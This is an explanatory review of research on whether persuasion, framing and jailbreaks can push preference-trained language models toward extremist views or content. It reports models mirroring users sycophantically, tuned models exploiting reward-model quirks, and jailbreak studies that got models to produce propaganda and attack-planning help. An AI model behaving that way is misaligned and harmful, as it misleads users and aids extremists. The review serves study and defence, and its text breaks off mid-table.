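# Can semantic manipulation push language models trained on human feedback toward extremist content?

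## How human feedback is used to make models harmless

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, a program that writes by predicting one word or word fragment after another, on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it, among other purposes, to keep models from producing extremist material and adopting extreme views. In 2024 McIntosh, Sušnjak and Liu claimed in *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems* that wording and conversational context alone can undo this protection, and concluded that RLHF is inadequate for aligning models with human values.

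They claim both that conversation can push models toward extremist content and that RLHF is to blame. The evidence could be good for one claim and poor for the other. A model might produce extremist content because its raters never saw a similar conversation, because they rewarded the wrong answers, or because its developer used a method other than RLHF. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

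"Extremist content" here means text that endorses, promotes or assists ideologically motivated violence or dehumanisation. A "semantic vulnerability" is a weakness that lets the meaning, framing or context of ordinary language draw a model away from its trained behaviour. A fictional frame, a false premise or a long run of argument would all count as semantic. The definition excludes two other known methods, which are garbled strings of characters that disrupt a model and further training that changes its weights (the numbers a network learns during training).

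### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Developers first adjust a network's weights so that it gives high probability to each next token (word or word fragment) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with stray dates, gambling legislation and search metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that same base model further, answered in two sentences and stopped.

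The prediction objective is the same for a manifesto as for an encyclopaedia article, so a base model also learns to continue extremist writing if its training data contains any. Unless the developer filtered that writing out beforehand, harmlessness has to come from later stages.

The next stage is supervised. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the same next-token training makes the network imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the standard method, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT with a team of about 40 contractors. This stage used roughly 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations. It also teaches the model the format of a conversation. Software marks each message as coming from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant, then joins the messages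 into one sequence of tokens, from which the network computes the next token. Messages from much earlier in the conversation, including the model's own replies, therefore still affect the current answer, which makes manipulation through context possible.

People then give feedback on the model's answers, usually by choosing between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) lists other kinds of feedback, including labels, corrections and written explanations. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected comparisons during live chats, in which crowdworkers chose between two replies at every turn.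 They collected the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more* harmful reply. This gave about 44,000 comparisons for harmlessness and about 118,000 for helpfulness.

These judgements are noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%.

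A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the choices. It reads a prompt with an answer and puts out a single number. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability. Suppose a prompt asks about a bombing. Answer a explains and condemns it, and scores 2.0; answer b makes excuses for it, and scores 0.5. Since σ(2.0 − 0.5) is about 0.82, the reward model predicts that a rater would choose a 82% of the time. The penalty for this prediction is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the rater actually made. It is 0.20 if the rater picked a and 1.70 if the rater picked b. Training adjusts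 the model's weights to reduce the penalty over all the comparisons.

In the last stage the reward model takes the raters' place. The language model writes answers to a fresh stock of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The quantity to maximise is

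E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt and y an answer to it; r(x, y) is the reward model's score; π is the model under training, or more exactly the probabilities that it gives to possible answers; π_ref is the starting model, which for InstructGPT was the model after the supervised stage; and E is the average over the prompts and over the answers that π writes. KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In this case it is the average, over the answers that π writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier π makes an answer than π_ref did. The developer chooses β, a positive number. A large β holds the model near its starting point, and a small one leaves more freedom to chase reward.

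The penalty exists because the reward model only estimates what raters like. To test how far that estimate can be trusted, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then tuned a language model against one reward model and checked it with the other. The two gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for tuning gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the language model had begun to exploit its quirks. The penalty also partly explains why tuning makes unwanted answers rare but does not reduce their probability to zero.

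### How a rule reaches the model

Neither formula contains a rule such as "do not praise terrorism". In the original form of RLHF, such a rule can act only through examples. Some training prompts have to touch on the subject, and the answers offered have to differ in how they treat it, since comparing two answers that both condemn an attack cannot teach the model to condemn attacks. A rater then has to notice the difference and choose accordingly, and the reward model has to learn the right feature. The rejected answers might differ from the chosen ones in praising violence, but they might also differ in certain words, in tone, or in lacking a stock phrase of refusal. Which of these a reward model has learned is an empirical question, and *SEAL*, by Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, proposes ways to measure how strongly intended values affect its scores. Finally, the language model has to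 apply what it learned from its training prompts to the prompts that users type.

InstructGPT shows that rules given to raters may have little influence on the model trained from their ratings. The rating form had a box for answers that encouraged, or failed to discourage, violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm, but the reward model's loss used only the raters' rankings, not this box. Contractors marked about 7% of the prompts in the comparison data as sensitive, and about 1% as asking for a moral judgement. For the final evaluations, the published guidelines told raters to mark down text that promotes violence and to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in most cases. But when labelling the training data, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first.

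Ouyang and colleagues report that their InstructGPT models mostly follow instructions even when harm could result. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size that had not been trained on human feedback. InstructGPT's training became the standard recipe for RLHF, but it did not cover refusing such requests, which Ouyang and colleagues left for later work. The model's compliance is therefore poor evidence that RLHF cannot teach refusal.

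Bai and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained some models with RLHF on helpfulness ratings alone and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. The helpful-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Since the training method was the same but the ratings differed, a good part of this difference is due to what people rewarded.

Bai and colleagues left "harmful" undefined and let crowdworkers interpret it themselves, hoping that variety among workers would make up for the lack of a standard. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, object that this avoids deciding what behaviour is acceptable. They also object, referring to a later Anthropic method, that asking which of two answers is less harmful tolerates harm as long as the alternative is worse. The Bradley–Terry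 formula partly supports them, because it uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer would change none of its predictions, so the scale has no built-in line below which an answer is unacceptable. If both answers in a pair excuse a massacre and raters prefer the more cautious one, the model learns that caution is better. The method can address this if the answers people compare include clean refusals and outright condemnations, so that these score highest. Whether this happened for a given topic depends on the data.

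Even good ratings cover only a tiny share of the ways someone can raise a subject, so a model's behaviour on every other wording depends on how well it generalises. Sometimes it generalises well. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, yet the model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, though Ouyang and colleagues checked this only with selected examples. The same model tended to accept false premises in questions, and its developers suspected that the training prompts contained few such questions. Anthropic's reward models gave a much higher score to a polished but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections than to an honest "I don't know". Researchers had written both answers, whereas the reward models had been trained only on text written by models. Bai and colleagues concluded that the reward models are not robust against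 deliberate attempts to fool them.

In terms of training, a semantic vulnerability is a failure to generalise. Raters disapproved of the content in the wordings they saw, but the model did not learn to reject the same content when it was worded differently. False premises are an instructive example because they can be written in ordinary language, without technical skill.

RLHF usually scores single answers rather than whole conversations, according to Lambert, although developers can model longer exchanges. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, for example, each episode consisted of one prompt and one scored answer. The score measures how good an answer is in its context, with no separate reward for holding a position under prolonged pressure. Anthropic's data did come from dialogues, typically with about four comparisons each, and its reward models were slightly more accurate on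 the first turn and about equally accurate across later turns. That is mildly reassuring for short chats, but it is little evidence about persuasion over dozens of turns, which would lie outside most of what those raters saw.

### DPO, AI feedback and checkable rewards

People often use "RLHF" for everything done to a model after pretraining. RLHF in the strict sense consists of collecting human comparisons, training a reward model on them, and using reinforcement learning against that reward model. Many models described as RLHF-trained were trained without one or more of these steps.

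Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the human comparisons and drops the rest. It rests on a piece of algebra. For the objective above, one can write down the best possible π for any given reward, and then turn the equation round so that the reward appears in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula for two answers to the same prompt cancels the extra term, because the formula depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. The developer can apply the resulting loss directly to the language model. It trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen answer compared with that of the rejected one, with both measured relative to the starting model. The aim is the same as in RLHF, but the model learns from a fixed set of pairs and doesn't have to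 generate answers and have them scored during training. RLHF, DPO and similar methods are collectively called preference training.

With AI feedback, a model does the judging in place of people. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's paper on the approach, starts from a model that has had RLHF for helpfulness only. Another model then compares answers for harmlessness, using written principles. OpenAI did something related for GPT-4. Classifiers built on GPT-4 itself checked whether outputs broke a set of human-written rules, and the results served as reward (*A Survey of Large Language Models*, 2023). Both techniques can give the judging model an explicit rule about terrorism, but the model being trained still learns from scored answers and has to generalise from them.

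Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not use preferences. A program checks whether a mathematics answer matches the key or whether code passes its tests, and the result is the reward. Most current reasoning models get their skill from this training. The checks do not cover political violence, so the training has no direct bearing on extremist content, though it may well have side effects.

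Developers mix these methods freely, as the recipes that Lambert and Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, describe make plain:

| Model | Training after the base stage | Reinforcement learning on learned preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Demonstrations, reward model, reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Several rounds of supervised examples, selection of the best of several sampled answers, and DPO | No |
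| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million supervised examples, DPO on about 1 million pairs, checkable rewards on about 10,000 prompts | No |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Over 100,000 reasoning examples, checkable rewards, about 800,000 filtered examples, a mixed final stage | Only in the final stage, next to checkable rewards |

Meta openly released the weights of both the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, which makes it convenient for researchers who want to study a model's internals. But as Tam points out, its training involved no reinforcement learning at any stage. An experiment that gets Llama 3.1 to produce harmful content is therefore evidence about preference training in general, and cannot show that the reinforcement learning in RLHF is at fault.

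Training recipes from 2026 differ even more from the original. Several developers now train a set of specialist models, each with its own examples and reinforcement learning, and then train a final model to match the specialists on text that the final model writes. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4, while GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before this last step. Human preferences are one of many training inputs for such a model, and the makers of leading commercial systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, have not published their full procedures. When manipulation succeeds against one of these models, outsiders usually cannot tell which stage failed. Comparisons that hold most things constant provide better evidence, such as a base model against its tuned version, or Anthropic's helpful-only models against those with harmlessness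 ratings added.

### Four outcomes

"Radicalising" a language model can mean any of four things, and writing on the subject tends to slide from one to another.

A model may write extremist text because it complies with a request, and the text need not match what the model would write in its own voice. Examples include the toxic output InstructGPT produces when instructed to and a recruiter's speech written for a novel. Ouyang and colleagues note that such text could serve as extra data for training a system that detects toxicity. They give this as one reason why it is hard to judge from the text alone whether an output does harm.

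A model may also state an extreme view by endorsing violence or dehumanisation when asked for its opinion. Here, "view" means the position stated in the answer and doesn't imply that the model believes it. Either outcome can occur without the other. A model might write fluent propaganda as an exercise but condemn the cause when asked about it. Another might agree with a user that some group deserves mistreatment but still refuse to write a propaganda leaflet.

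Keeping an extreme view in later answers is a stronger result than stating it once, but a conversation does not change the model's weights. If a model repeats the view five turns later, it is still computing its reply from the earlier turns, so it may only be staying consistent with them. A proper test would change the subject and return to it, ask from a different angle, or open a new conversation. In a new conversation the view should be gone, unless the product stores memories between chats or someone has trained the model further since.

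A model that only returns text to a chat window has no means of acting on an extreme view it states. If the same model were connected to tools that send messages, run code or spend money, it could act on that view, or it could state the view and carry on with its assigned work as before. We cannot tell which would happen from a transcript in which the model says extreme things. To find out, someone has to give it the tools in a controlled setting and record how it uses them.

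## Experiments that shift a model's stated views in conversation

The claim that RLHF is inadequate comes from a conversation experiment. McIntosh and colleagues asked four commercial language models 30 controversial questions from across the political spectrum, including the extreme left and extreme right. The researchers examined the models' first answers, applied "ideological conditioning" prompts, and then assessed whether the answers had changed and whether the changes persisted. They liken the tactics to semantic conditioning in people, in which a word gains an emotional association by repeatedly appearing beside words that already have it.

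The researchers report that the conditioning worked. The study's abstract describes the design and conclusions, but it does not name the four models, explain how the researchers scored answers, or give any figures. The size of the effect is therefore unclear, and the shift could have appeared on a handful of the 30 questions or on nearly all of them. The abstract also does not explain how they tested retention, for instance whether they changed the subject and then came back to it.

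McIntosh and colleagues saw the effects of RLHF in the models' first answers, but concluded that it only partly offset the conditioning. They also concluded that RLHF represents human values poorly, because it often reflects the predefined values of the groups that control the models. Surveys that compare models' answers with those of different populations test this second conclusion better than attempts to talk a model out of its answers.

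### What four closed models can show about RLHF

If RLHF offset part of the conditioning, the models would have moved further without it, which counts in RLHF's favour. Showing that RLHF caused the rest of the movement would require giving the same conditioning prompts to a version of the model without RLHF, such as its base version, and finding that it moves less. The abstract mentions no such comparison, and vendors of commercial models rarely offer the base version.

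An outside tester also cannot be sure that a cautious first answer came from RLHF, since the developer's standing instructions or a separate filter could produce one too. Context also moves untuned models. A base model given ten pages of monarchist argument will tend to continue arguing for monarchy. Some of the malleability therefore probably predates the RLHF, and the four-model experiment cannot separate that part from any that RLHF added. Vendors have since replaced the models they were selling in 2024, which makes it hard to go back and test this.

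McIntosh and colleagues attribute the weakness to models' limited grasp of subtle differences in wording. If they are right, models that understand language better should be harder to sway, but later results mostly suggest the opposite.

*Large Language Models Are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) also reports that five chatbots all tended to agree with opinionated statements, though to different degrees. *German Voter Personas can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect* (Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) reports that when chatbots were given German-language biographies of politicians and voters, their answers leaned towards the politics of the person described. Personas from the right-wing populist party Alternative für Deutschland had a stronger influence than others. The word "radicalize" in the title is based on these results and on the inference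 that such agreement could amplify extremist views.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), in *GermanPartiesQA*, ran a similar test on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, using details of leading German parliamentarians. They could also steer the answers, but thought "personalization to the given context" described this better than sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement). Another paper calls much the same behaviour radicalisation.

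### Debate, persuasion and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured this kind of shift in more detail by asking a model a question, giving it a task, and then asking the same question again.

In some trials, two models talked to each other. In debates, models from different developers took opposite sides and tried to convince each other using any strategy. In persuasion trials, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a single assigned technique, such as presenting facts, appealing to values or citing the views of high-status people. Both tasks used 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas, and the researchers repeated each task with three random seeds to average out chance differences between runs. The safety queries came from WildJailbreak, an existing collection of prompts for testing safeguards,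 and the researchers picked ones that one model would answer and the other would refuse. They generated the dilemmas from 39 moral principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*.

In other trials, no one tried to persuade the model. It read up to 80,000 words of text connected with a political or historical figure, or it researched the same topics on the web. Half of the 14 topics leaned conservative and half progressive. Before and after this reading or research, the model supported or opposed each of 51 survey statements on issues such as gun control, abortion and single-use plastics.

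Geng and colleagues also tested whether a change in a model's stated views carries over into its actions. They either asked the model what it would do or gave it a task with made-up tools, where the choice of tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies a view on veganism. They used GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify which position each action reflected.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model changed its stated view (before the slash) and its behaviour (after the slash). The persuasion column covers the technique of presenting facts.

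| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
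| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Every assigned persuasion technique changed GPT-5's stated view more often than open debate did. Debate changed it in more than half of cases, the use of facts in nearly three-quarters, and the other four techniques in 61% to 66%. DeepSeek V3.1, however, shifted less under every technique than in debate, and the technique made almost no difference for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly released OpenAI model.

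For GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the researchers also varied the length of the conversation from two to ten rounds. Most of the change in stated views came early, while changes in behaviour kept growing as the conversation went on. Unusually, debate changed Claude 4 Sonnet's actions (40.0%) more often than its stated views (24.9%), so measuring only its stated views would have underestimated the effect.

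GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1 changed relatively little after reading, which Geng and colleagues attribute to a limited ability to learn from long texts. In a later summary, AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng writes that more capable models often showed larger shifts, as if they absorbed the accumulated text more deeply. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models shift because they fail to understand language. An argument can have more effect on a model that follows it well, although Claude 4 Sonnet's modest shifts in debate show that capability alone does not determine how far a model moves. Geng opens the summary by describing Grok 4 as "trained on" conservative philosophy, but Grok 4 only had the text in its context, and its weights did not change.

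### What counts as a shift

In these figures, a shift is any change of answer, whether from refusing a dangerous request to agreeing to help or the reverse. Geng and colleagues report that Claude 4 Sonnet often refused the safety queries, which made it more likely to persuade the other model that a query might be harmful. Some of the recorded shifts, perhaps including a good number of GPT-5's, were therefore towards caution. The 54.7% figure does not separate these from shifts towards compliance.

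The researchers also asked for a degree of agreement from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. They scored each change as follows:

change = y_after − y_before, if y_before was below 50

change = y_before − y_after, if y_before was above 50

Suppose a model starts at 80. If a debate brings it down to 50, it scores +30, which the study counts as successful persuasion. If the debate hardens its view to 95, it scores −15, which counts as a failure. After debate, GPT-5 averaged +29.2 and Claude 4 Sonnet averaged +19.1. A positive score means that a model moved away from the side it started on, first toward the neutral point. These averages therefore don't measure radicalisation, since a model that took its original opinion to an extreme would lower them.

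The direction of the shift is easier to see in the reading trials, where stated views moved on balance towards the politics of the text. GPT-5 initially gave the conservative answer to 21.6% of the survey questions. Conservative texts raised this share by 7.2 points, while progressive texts lowered it by 1.4. Geng and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a model that already gives mostly progressive answers has little room to move further that way. Grok 4 fits this explanation, since it started with 41.3% conservative answers and moved 15.2 points in the progressive direction after reading progressive texts.

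Those are net figures, and they are much smaller than the share of answers that changed. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading, but its net movement towards the text, averaged over the conservative and progressive topics, was only 4.3 points. If both sets of topics count equally, about a third of the changed answers moved against the politics of the text.

Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The main results don't include how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question twice with nothing in between. GPT-5's stated political views seem fairly stable, since only 1.7% of them changed after web research. The behaviour measure is harder to trust, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 changed their actions about as often after research as after reading, even though research moved their stated views less. A steady background rate of erratic tool choices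 would produce that pattern. Behavioural change also grew over longer persuasion trials, which is better evidence of a real effect on actions.

Even a real shift need not be a fault. People change their minds when they hear a good argument, and an assistant that never changed its position on a hard moral dilemma, whatever anyone told it, would be a poor partner in thinking. In her AIhub summary, Geng leaves open which of a model's views should change and which should stay fixed. One promising approach is a track in *BeliefShift*, a 2026 benchmark, that tests whether models can distinguish what it calls evidence-driven revision from drift under conversational pressure.

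For ten of the political questions, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences in each text closest in meaning to the question, up to 200 at a time. Grok 4 had shifted in 90% of cases when given the full conservative texts, and it still shifted in 83% to 90% without those sentences. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. But when they gave Grok 4 *only* the relevant sentences from the conservative texts, it shifted in 77% to 90% of cases. For this model and these texts, either the framing or the specific information seems to be enough on its own, which is not what one would expect from a careful reader weighing evidence.

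A question's wording can also change a model's answer without offering any argument, which is a clear semantic vulnerability. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compares matched questions that differ in contested political terms or in the assumptions they contain. Built-in assumptions moved the answers of open-weight models by an average of 1.22 points on the study's stance scale, and contested terms moved them by 0.88. For some models, changing the terms reversed the side they took.

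Prompting does not always shift a model's stated views. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues using several prompting methods, including arguing for the opposite side and changing the language. The model's stance stayed the same across all the methods in 118 of the 216 combinations of issue and model.

### From persuadable to radicalised

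A model is persuadable if argument or framing changes its stated view. It is radicalised only if it moves towards endorsing violence or dehumanisation. Changing sides on single-use plastics or moving from 80 to 50 on a moral dilemma is not radicalisation. McIntosh and colleagues included extreme positions among their questions, but their abstract does not show how far the models moved towards them.

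Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, came closer to testing this directly. They had two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, talk to each other for 30 turns. One copy played a human character whose age, religion, politics and other traits came from a real respondent to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The other tried to make the character's beliefs more extreme. They created 3,309 such characters.

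The influencing model targeted either a belief that the character already considered important, which the researchers call resonance, or one that the character considered unimportant, which they call persuasion. In matched control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns the character filled in a questionnaire, which the researchers left out of the conversation history so that it could not affect later replies. The questions covered how important the belief was, how much more warmly the character felt towards its supporters than its opponents, and how much money and time the character would give to it. They also covered whether the character accepted violent protest and whether it would go to war.

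All six measures ended higher than in the controls, and the effect was larger when the influencer worked on beliefs the character already held. The result on violence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Under persuasion, support for violent protest fell at first, as it did in the control conversations, and a small, statistically significant gap between the two appeared only after about ten turns. Willingness to go to war was higher than in the controls throughout. Under resonance, most measures rose sharply early on, then levelled off or declined.

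Because of the controls, this is stronger evidence that the shift was induced than a simple before-and-after count would be. But the beliefs were mostly innocuous. The paper's examples of important beliefs include that retirement improves quality of life and that time outdoors is good for health, and its unimportant ones include that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. A character that becomes more willing to fight for beliefs like these has become more extreme in one sense, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same pressure would lead a model to endorse an actual extremist movement, whose slogans and arguments its developer has probably trained it to reject.

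The target was also instructed to play a particular person. People's views can harden under this sort of pressure, so a good imitation's should too. Seckin and colleagues consider whether the scores might instead reflect numerical drift or agreeableness. They respond that scores also rose for beliefs related to the targeted one but stayed low for an unrelated one. This is reasonable evidence against drift, but it does not rule out role-play, because a convincing imitation of a person would also shift on related beliefs.

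Two other open models gave qualitatively similar results. The target sometimes dropped its role and said it was a neutral AI with no feelings or money, but excluding those answers did not change the overall pattern. An alternative wording of the question about war did give different results, apparently because it triggered the model's safeguards more often. Since the target was a Llama 3.1 model, the experiment is evidence about preference training in general, not RLHF in the strict sense.

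Models tend not to escalate their views in conversation when no one is trying to push them. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), models discussed a topic with no assigned sides and filled in a stance questionnaire after every turn. Each model settled at its own level and did not simply reinforce its first leaning. When the researchers assigned sides, some models drifted towards neutrality, GPT models told to oppose a proposition sometimes became more supportive of it, and Grok kept an extreme stance throughout. "Extreme" here means a position at the end of a scale and does not imply violence.

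*PoliticsBench* (2026) put models through political role-play in several stages and found that their broad political tendencies were fairly stable. Most models argued both sides and then settled on a compromise. Models therefore seem to move towards extremity only when someone pushes them, and the escalation that Seckin and colleagues recorded came from a partner instructed to cause it.

### How long a shift lasts

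McIntosh and colleagues say they assessed retention, but the later experiments add little about it. Geng and colleagues took their second measurement immediately after the conversation or reading. They leave how long a shift lasts, and whether it fades, to future studies. Seckin and colleagues also leave for later work whether a radicalised character would keep its position under repeated questioning or counterargument.

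*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracks patterns inside a model while it goes along with a user's misleading ideas. At the end of one such conversation, the researchers sent a single message asking the model to review everything it had written and report any problems. The model criticised its own replies, and the internal patterns moved part of the way back. This may be because the model switched roles, from sympathetic companion to critic. If so, neither position was ever a settled conviction.

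The design of *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) would also work for studying political views. The researchers press a model to accept a wrong answer to a factual multiple-choice question and then try to undo the effect. In one condition they tell the model to reset but leave the earlier messages in place, and in another they delete the messages. If a political shift survived the instruction to reset but disappeared when the messages were deleted, it would have lasted only because those messages were still in the model's context.

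In practice, the effect on users depends on how much old text a product keeps. Geng and colleagues point to the memory features developers have added to assistants, which can carry material from one session to the next.

### Training as an explanation

A comparison of 13 assistants suggests that preference training does not by itself make models easy to sway, because the steadiest assistants did not come from developers who avoid it. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who talked to each assistant in Brazilian Portuguese about 38 topics, ranging from abortion and the death penalty to vaccines and pension reform. For each topic, one simulated user supported a claim, another opposed it and a third was undecided. Each conversation lasted five turns. In one version the user pressed the assistant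 for its opinion, and in another the user argued a case without asking for one. A separate model then judged which side the assistant's last reply had taken.

The researchers call an assistant sycophantic on a topic if it sided with the supporter in one conversation and with the opponent in the other. The median assistant did so on 50% of topics when users asked for its opinion and on 79% when they argued. The paper's abstract gives rates two to three times higher under debate, but that range fits only one of the 13 assistants, Llama 4 Maverick, and does not fit the medians. In one argument about abortion, Claude Opus 4.6 said in the fourth turn that it would stop playing devil's advocate. Some models made concessions even on settled science, when users argued against vaccines or evolution.

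The assistants differed widely in how often they mirrored the user. When users argued, Llama 4 Maverick mirrored them on 95% of topics, Claude Opus 4.6 on 37%, Kimi K2 on 24% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8%. Kimi K2 mirrored users less when they argued than when they asked. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that mirroring results from training and that developers can reduce it. Most of them work for Maritaca AI, whose two assistants in the test mirrored users on 92% and 79% of topics, so self-interest is unlikely to explain the ranking.

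Haiku 4.5 took the same side with all or most of its users on about 60% of topics, so its steadiness does not come only from declining to take sides. It does seem reluctant to fill in questionnaires. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys models after long conversations with copies of themselves, and Haiku 4.5 declined to complete either of its two questionnaires. On as many as a fifth of topics, Haiku 4.5 argued against the user's side, whichever side that was, so its position on those topics depended on the user as much as if it had always agreed.

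This comparison does not isolate preference training either, because the assistants differ in size, data and every stage of tuning. It does count against the claim that training on preferences unavoidably makes models easy to sway, since Anthropic helped to develop that kind of training and one of its models was the hardest to sway. However, in a more direct comparison, which Nogueira and colleagues cite, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy over several turns and found that alignment tuning increased it, while greater model size reduced it. Both findings can be true, because tuning may usually make models more agreeable, as raters often reward agreement, and a developer may still be able to train much of that agreeableness away.

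Experiments with further training also suggest that the choice of training material matters a good deal. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides and colleagues (2025) tried to give models finely graded political positions. They found that fine-tuning had a much larger effect than explicit prompts, which made only minor refinements. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) examines which users models yield to, using both controlled conversations and reconstructed arguments from the website Debate.org. Several families of models adopted the positions of left-leaning users more readily than those of right-leaning ones. When the researchers adapted a model on different political material, this order could change substantially.

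## Tests of whether models will write extremist material

Researchers test whether models will write material an extremist could use by asking for propaganda, recruitment messages or attack plans and grading the answers. These requests are tested directly because a model can change its stated view in conversation without writing any such material. The earliest test in this section predates assistants trained on human preferences, so it shows what later training had to prevent.

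### GPT-3 before preference training

McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, tested GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI later developed into InstructGPT. GPT-3 had not been trained to refuse requests. OpenAI controlled who could use it, and McGuffie and Newhouse had access through a programme for academics because they studied extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

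With no slanted text in its context, GPT-3 gave mostly accurate and neutral answers about extremist movements. When the researchers asked whether the figure behind the QAnon conspiracy theory was a military intelligence official, it answered that there was no evidence. When they asked again after giving it some text in a believer's voice, it answered yes. GPT-3 also continued neo-Nazi forum threads in several distinct voices, wrote manifestos for different ideologies and produced antisemitic comments in Russian. The same research centre had needed 10 to 12 hours of further training to get manifestos out of the earlier GPT-2, and everything GPT-2 wrote afterwards sounded like a manifesto.

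McGuffie and Newhouse report no success rate. They took their samples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, to avoid picking only the best. They judged the texts by features that research links to online radicalisation, such as a strong group identity and the appearance of a large movement. They did not test the texts on readers, but recommended a survey to find out whether people would believe them. They use "radicalisation" to mean a process in which people become more committed to violent extremism, so the risk in their title is a risk to readers.

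The QAnon answers also support the suggestion that some of the malleability in models predates RLHF, since a little context was enough to reverse a base model's position.

By 2024, models had safeguards that researchers needed to get past. For *Generating Terror* (2024), Weimann, Pack and colleagues collected 49 jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's restrictions, from public websites. The team kept eight that were short and quick to find, reasoning that extremists would prefer these, and tried them on five models with requests for polarising content, disinformation, recruitment, tactical learning and attack planning. Some requests were direct, and others asked for the same help through a hypothetical scenario or a story. Because the team chose jailbreaks for convenience, the study tested what an unskilled person could do, and a determined attacker might do better.

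### XGUARD and the severity of an answer

*XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that uses the same categories, except that it merges polarising content and disinformation into a single category, propaganda. Its 3,840 prompts come from one template with six variables, including the platform, the supposed speaker, the subject and the scenario. There are only eight scenarios, each used in 480 prompts with different details, so the prompts are less varied than their number suggests.

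The researchers ran the prompts on six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that produced extremist content. They also tried two defences on five of the models: fine-tuning (further training) and adding examples of safer answers to the prompt.

| Model | No defence | After safety fine-tuning | Safer examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.3% | 74.1% | 82.9% |
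| DeepSeek R1 7B | 82.8% | 67.8% | 44.1% |
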